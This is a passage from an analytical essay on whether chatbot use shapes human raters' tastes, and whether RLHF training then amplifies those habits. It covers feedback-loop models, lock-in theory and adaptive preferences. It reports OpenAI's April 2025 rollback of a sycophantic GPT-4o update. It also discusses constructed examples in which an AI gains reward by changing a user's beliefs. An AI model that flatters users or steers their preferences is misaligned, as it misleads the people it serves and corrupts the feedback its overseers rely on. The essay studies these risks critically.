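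The study was a trial of the method, and its numbers are weak evidence. Only the change in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.045), and testing five qualities will produce at least one result that strong by chance about a fifth of the time. Homework made up 69% of the conversations. An email on the same subject doesn't prove that the person acted on the advice. People who give high ratings the first time also tend to give lower ones the second time, even if nothing has happened in between, because their ratings have more room to fall. A better test would have a comparison group rate the answer again after the same delay but before using it.

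With that addition and randomly assigned formats, delayed ratings would be one of the most useful designs. If the preference for conventional answers shrank after raters had used them, raters had been rewarding an appearance of clarity, but if it held or grew, they had seen a real advantage from the start. Kirk and colleagues argue from their trial that short-term preferences, which developers usually train on, overestimate people's long-term approval of a warm manner. Nobody has yet shown whether they also overestimate long-term approval of bulleted lists.

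### The shortage of unexposed raters

Every estimate of $\beta$ needs raters with different amounts of exposure to chatbots. Raters with no exposure are disappearing, because even people who avoid chatbots read text that chatbots wrote. New users of a rating site can't take their place, since Arena's later arrivals were already harsher than earlier ones when they cast their first recorded vote.

Comparing heavy users with moderate ones is a poor substitute. If liking for bullets levels off early, the two groups will like them about equally. A researcher would then estimate a $\beta$ near zero and wrongly conclude that the taste for bullets was there from the start.

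Judgments from 2023 are hard to replace. Developers and data companies that kept their early comparisons, with the full text of both answers, could ask today's raters to judge the same pairs. This would be less convincing than having the same people judge twice, but it would cover the period when exposure to chatbots grew fastest.

Researchers could also avoid the shortage of unexposed raters by inventing a convention, such as putting every caution in a numbered note at the end or beginning each answer with a one-line verdict in capitals. No rater would have months of practice with it, so researchers could randomly assign people from the same population to an exposed group and an almost unexposed one. After two months and a break, they could compare the groups' choices to see how strong a preference exposure can create, and use timed tasks to see how much of that preference came from skill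 in using the convention. The results would be only indirect evidence of how much of the existing preference for headings and bullets came from exposure.

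## Whether training should follow standards that chatbots helped to form

Until someone runs such experiments, developers have to train on ratings that may partly reflect habit. They usually reduce errors in ratings by collecting more ratings, but that would not correct for habit.

### Why more raters do not cure a shared habit

Raters misread answers, lose concentration and click the wrong button. These errors are independent and go in both directions, so they tend to cancel out. Suppose raters with no habit would pick the bulleted version of an answer half the time. A sample of 100 votes will typically miss that figure by about 5 percentage points, and a sample of 10,000 by about half a point.

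If chatbot use has made raters 8 points more likely to pick the bulleted version, it will get about 58% of the vote in both samples, give or take 5 points with 100 votes and half a point with 10,000. The larger sample only makes the developer more certain of the shifted figure. Checking whether raters agree with one another won't reveal the shift either, because people with the same habit will agree.

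Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, describe a similar problem formally. They suspect that raters who work under stressful conditions, for example with violent or abusive material, may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort. This is a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, and it isn't about chatbot use. But their formula would apply to any lasting change in raters:

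$$P_s(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-[r_s(A) - r_s(B)]}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula, except that the rewards $r_s(A)$ and $r_s(B)$ now depend on the rater's state $s$. For Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk the state is mainly distress. For our purposes it can be how much assistant-written text the rater has read. A reward model learns from the votes of raters in every state, so it learns an average. If a fraction $f$ of the votes come from raters whose state changes their chance of picking A by $\delta$, the average is

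$$\bar{P} = p_0 + f\delta$$

where $p_0$ is the chance without the change. If regular chatbot users cast 80% of the votes, and regular use adds 10 points to the bulleted version's chances, the average is 0.50 + 0.8 × 0.10, or 0.58. The number of raters does not appear in the formula.

Raters who work in similar conditions also give a developer less information than the same number of independent raters would. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give the example of 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between the judgments of people in the same group. They are about as informative as 48 independent raters. Nobody has measured this correlation among the raters who train assistants. Such a correlation would make the 58% less precise but would not move it back towards 50%.

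Training can then enlarge the shift. A win rate of 58% corresponds to a reward advantage of 0.32. Developers usually penalise a model for straying too far from its starting point, and a smaller penalty lets the advantage have more effect. In the ideal case that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk analyse, the advantage multiplies the odds that the model will write the bulleted version rather than the plain one by 1.4 when the penalty is 1 and by 25 when it is 0.1.

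### From one model's style to the next model's ratings

People may have acquired this habit by reading earlier assistants' responses, which would make it part of a loop rather than an outside influence on training. A model's style affects what people read, which shapes their taste, and their taste affects the ratings that train the next model.

Suppose a developer changes something that makes 4% more of its assistant's answers contain lists. Call the loop strength the size of the further change in the next model for each point of change in this one. If it is 0.3, the 4 points lead to another 1.2 points in the next model, those lead to another 0.36, and so on. The total is

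$$4 \times (1 + 0.3 + 0.3^2 + \dots) = \frac{4}{1 - 0.3} \approx 5.7$$

so the loop makes the original push about 1.4 times as large. The strengths in the table are invented.

| Loop strength | First model | Second model | Third model | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.0 | 5.2 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.9 | 4.0 | 7.6 | 10.8 | 40 |
| −0.3 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| −0.9 | 4.0 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 2.1 |

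At a strength of 0.9, the push eventually grows tenfold, but it reaches only 26 points after ten models. At 1 or more, it would grow until every answer had a list. A negative strength means that exposure makes people weary of lists, so raters resist them and the change shrinks. At −0.9, they resist so strongly that the increase nearly disappears in the second model, then returns in the third.

Nobody has measured the strength of this loop for any convention. The effects of its links multiply, so one weak link is enough to keep the whole loop weak. If raters mostly read text from other sources, or if the developer's written guidelines settle when to use lists, a change in one model's style will have little effect on the next model, however easily people form habits. A convention could also reinforce itself for a year or two and then put people off, since the mere-exposure effect is largest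 for newcomers and people in the month-long trial tired of extra warmth.

### What the lock-in studies add

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025), the best-known formal treatment of such a loop, models beliefs rather than style. In the model, one AI and a group of users all try to estimate the same unknown quantity. Each user combines their own noisy observations with the opinion of the AI, which learns from what the users believe. Users treat the AI's opinion as independent evidence, although it already reflects their own opinions. They therefore count the same evidence twice, and the AI learns the resulting beliefs and passes them back to everyone.

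Let $N$ be the number of participants including the AI, $\lambda_1$ the weight the AI gives to each user's belief, and $\lambda_2$ the weight each user gives to the AI's. Qiu and colleagues proved that if

$$(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

the group never settles on the true value, however much evidence it collects. In their computer runs it became confident of a false one. Below the threshold, it finds the truth. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough to cross it, although people may give the AI less weight as the group grows.

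The theorem doesn't apply directly to style, because there is no true value for how many bullets an answer should have. But developers can still make the mistake it describes. If last year's assistant helped to produce this year's votes for bullets, a developer who treats those votes as fresh evidence that bullets are good is counting some of the evidence twice.

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop, using language models to play 100 people and the authority they consulted. On each of four controversial topics, the simulated people ended up near one extreme. But the researchers had instructed them to consult the authority and revise their views, and gave them no new outside evidence.

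The evidence from real users is weaker. Qiu and colleagues studied a year of conversations from WildChat, a public site that gave people access to ChatGPT's models, and measured how varied the ideas in users' messages were, mainly on morality, politics and religion. The trend in variety turned downward at each of the three switches to a newer model version for which they had data. Over the whole year, though, variety fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 Turbo users. When the researchers followed the site's heaviest users individually, all six measures showed a loss of variety after updates, but only two of the results were statistically reliable. Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence because something else may have changed on those dates. They also measured only what people wrote about, so they can't tell whether people's taste in answers narrowed.

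### Training on wants that the assistant can change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) examines systems that learn to satisfy people whose wants they can change. In its main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. He dislikes them at first and scores the experience at −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he scores each later exposure at +100. A system that maximises the sum of his scores over three or more rounds will convert him, because the later scores outweigh the first.

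Scoring everything by Bob's original wishes avoids that result, but it would also score someone who started out as a believer by his old wishes, even if he later changed his mind. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob again every year may not help, because once he is a believer he may repeat that he wants more conspiracy theories. Developers already retrain assistants on new ratings, so they face the same problem. If reading bulleted answers has made raters prefer them, the raters will favor them in new ratings too.

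Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing wants should count, including their current wants, their final wants and the wants they would have developed without the AI. Each failed on some example. Some encouraged the system to influence people in ways they might not want, and others were so cautious that the system often did nothing. Under the most cautious option, the system may act only if each version of the person, before and after any change, prefers the result to having no system at all. Whether people are used to plain answers or bulleted ones, they would probably prefer either format to no answer, so this rule would permit both and give no basis for choosing between them.

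These constructed examples prove that a training objective can reward influence, but they don't show how often real assistants exert it. Ordinary preference training also gives a model little reason to plan a gradual change in its readers' taste, because raters usually judge one answer or a short conversation. The loop in the table doesn't require such a plan, only that each round of training favours what the previous round made popular.

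### Reasons to follow the raters of today

Today's raters resemble the people who will read the answers much more than the raters of 2023 did. If users now expect headings and find plain answers bare, leaving headings out will serve them worse, wherever that expectation came from. Conventions also become more useful as more people share them. A reader who knows that warnings come at the end can find them without reading the rest, and would lose that advantage if developers moved them.

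There is also a cost to holding people to old standards. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model people whose personal assistants keep a running estimate of their values and pull them towards it. The world changes, and people do better when their values change with it. For one person in a steadily changing world, ignoring the influence of other people, their rules imply that the person's values trail behind by

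$$\frac{v}{w}\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)$$

Here $v$ is the speed at which the world changes, $w$ is how quickly the person learns from experience, $\alpha$ is the strength of the assistant's pull and $\lambda$ is how quickly the assistant updates its estimate. If $\alpha$ is 0.5 and $\lambda$ is 0.1, the person trails six times as far behind as they would without an assistant, but only twice as far if $\lambda$ is 0.5. The model contains no data about real people, but it gives developers a reason to keep collecting new ratings instead of treating those of 2023 as permanent.

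Another reason to follow raters' standards is that overriding them is paternalistic. A developer that decides people only think they like headings is substituting its own taste for theirs. Its staff read assistants' answers all day, so they have probably formed stronger habits than anyone else.

### Reasons to distrust them

In *Sour Grapes* (2016, first published in 1983), the social theorist Jon Elster asks why we should judge social arrangements by how well they satisfy people's wants, if the arrangements have shaped those wants. The title comes from the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. He no longer wants them, so if we only counted satisfied wants, we would see no loss in keeping the grapes from him. Elster calls a want that has adjusted to the available options an adaptive preference.

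If raters rarely see good plain answers, their approval of the usual style is poor evidence that it is the best one, because they have had little to compare it with. Anyone can ask an assistant to stop using bullets, though, so people mostly go without plain answers because they don't think to ask for them.

*Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (Colburn, 2011) explains more precisely what is wrong with the fox's change of mind. Wants often form unconsciously, as hunger does, and that is fine. In Colburn's view, the trouble with adaptive preferences is that they depend on covert influence, which works only if the person is unaware of it. The fox could hardly go on believing that the grapes are sour if he admitted why he thinks so. Most tastes in layout are probably not like this, since a rater can learn that she likes headings out of habit and still like them. But if she learns that she chose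 an answer because it flattered her, she may well want to withdraw her vote.

Some critics object to treating preferences as the target at all. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) review research from psychology and economics in which people form preferences by choosing, often on the spot, instead of recalling them. On this account, both the assistant and the rating form help to produce the ratings that developers use to train the assistant. They also distinguish short-term wants from goals, identity and lasting values. A quick vote between two answers may capture only the short-term want. Kanwal and Tran want developers to take responsibility for how assistants change people's preferences over time, and to favour changes that people would endorse on reflection.

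Chatbots' influence on raters' standards weakens the charge of paternalism, because an assistant that gives people the usual style is also shaping their taste. Training on raters' votes without adjusting them is therefore a choice about what people will come to like. But it doesn't follow that developers know better than raters, so developers need some other source of authority to adjust the votes.

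*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that assistants should be trained to follow standards for their role, which everyone affected negotiates and agrees on. Such standards might require an assistant to admit when it is unsure, which would protect useful hedges even when raters dislike them. They would give less guidance on bullet points, and the people negotiating them would also be chatbot users, so chatbots may have shaped their views too.

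The two sides are easier to reconcile if we consider the harm a mistaken habit would do. Developers can reasonably follow current taste on headings, because if raters are wrong to favour them, users only have to scroll more than necessary and can ask for something else. But developers shouldn't let votes justify flattery or false certainty, whether the preference comes from habit or not, because these can lead people to act on bad advice and never trace it to the assistant's manner.

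### The rollback of April 2025

OpenAI already made this mistake with flattery when it released an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic on 24 and 25 April 2025. The problem was clear by 27 April, and the company began restoring the earlier version the next day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of how the update came to be released.

Automated tests had generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it released the new version because of the users' reaction. It later called this the wrong decision. OpenAI believes that the thumbs data and the other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy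 in check.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with a manner that pleases people at first but annoys them within days. It should help less with habit, because a taste that people acquire slowly will look exactly like growing long-term satisfaction.

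The update was also easy to catch because the model changed within two days, so users could compare it with the one they remembered. If each new version had been only slightly more flattering than the last, people might have adjusted and complained much less. The rollback therefore isn't evidence that habit distorts ratings, but it shows that users in a trial can approve of a model despite a fault that a few people have already noticed. OpenAI has since committed to holding back a release over such concerns even when user trial results look good.

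### What developers could record, report and vary

The easiest remedy is to record the date of every absolute verdict, as Chen and colleagues advise, and to use the dates in training. Suppose users accepted 70% of a model's answers in 2025, but accept only 60% of the same saved answers in 2026. If a company pools the two years without dates, its reward model will link the drop to features of the text. If the newer models in the data happen to write shorter answers, the reward model may learn to score short answers lower, although only the raters' standard changed. Dates let the company estimate the change in standards separately.

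Recording raters' chatbot use would also help. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that preference datasets often include timestamps but usually lack a record of what raters have been exposed to. Asking raters a few questions about their chatbot use every six months would supply this information at little cost.

Developers could also report two scores for each new model, one by current raters' standard and one by a fixed standard. Suppose a new model's answers have an acceptance rate of 72% in 2026.

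| | Accepted in 2025 | Accepted in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Old model's saved answers | 70% | 60% |
| New model's answers | not yet released | 72% |

Satisfaction has barely risen, from 70% to 72%, when each model is judged by the standards of its time. But the same raters who accept 72% of the new model's answers accept only 60% of the old one's, so the model has improved a good deal. By the standard of 2025, the new model would score about 80%, if raters have become stricter about both models to the same degree. A company would need to publish both the 72% and the 80% to show that its model has improved but its users are hardly any happier.

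For votes that compare two answers, a company could train one reward model on old votes and another on new ones, then score the same pairs with both. Where the two models rank a pair differently, raters' taste may have changed, and researchers could check whether readers do better with the answer that the newer votes favour. Training on the old votes alone would be a mistake because it would lock in the taste of 2023, a problem Carroll and colleagues warn about.

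None of this exposes raters to styles they have never seen, so developers have to show them some. A company could rewrite a small share of answers in plain prose before sending them to raters, keeping the content the same, so that raters regularly have a good plain answer to choose. It could also run the experiment that randomly assigns people a plain or a conventional assistant on some of its own users. This would measure how much reading changes taste, which is the least certain step in the loop. Qiu and colleagues point out that the companies running chatbots are best placed to run such trials, although outsiders could do something similar with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers. Some people would get an assistant they like less, so the company should ask for consent and keep the group small.

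Letting users pick their own style seems simpler and respects their choices, but most will probably keep the default, as nearly all Google users did when they could switch. OpenAI promised a choice of default personalities after the rollback, and participants in the study by Kirk and colleagues thought better of assistants that ask people about their preferences than of ones that infer them from chat history. An assistant that adapts to each person automatically creates a separate loop for each person. Qiu and colleagues expect this to shrink the echo chamber without removing it, since each user would hear their own past preferences repeated back.
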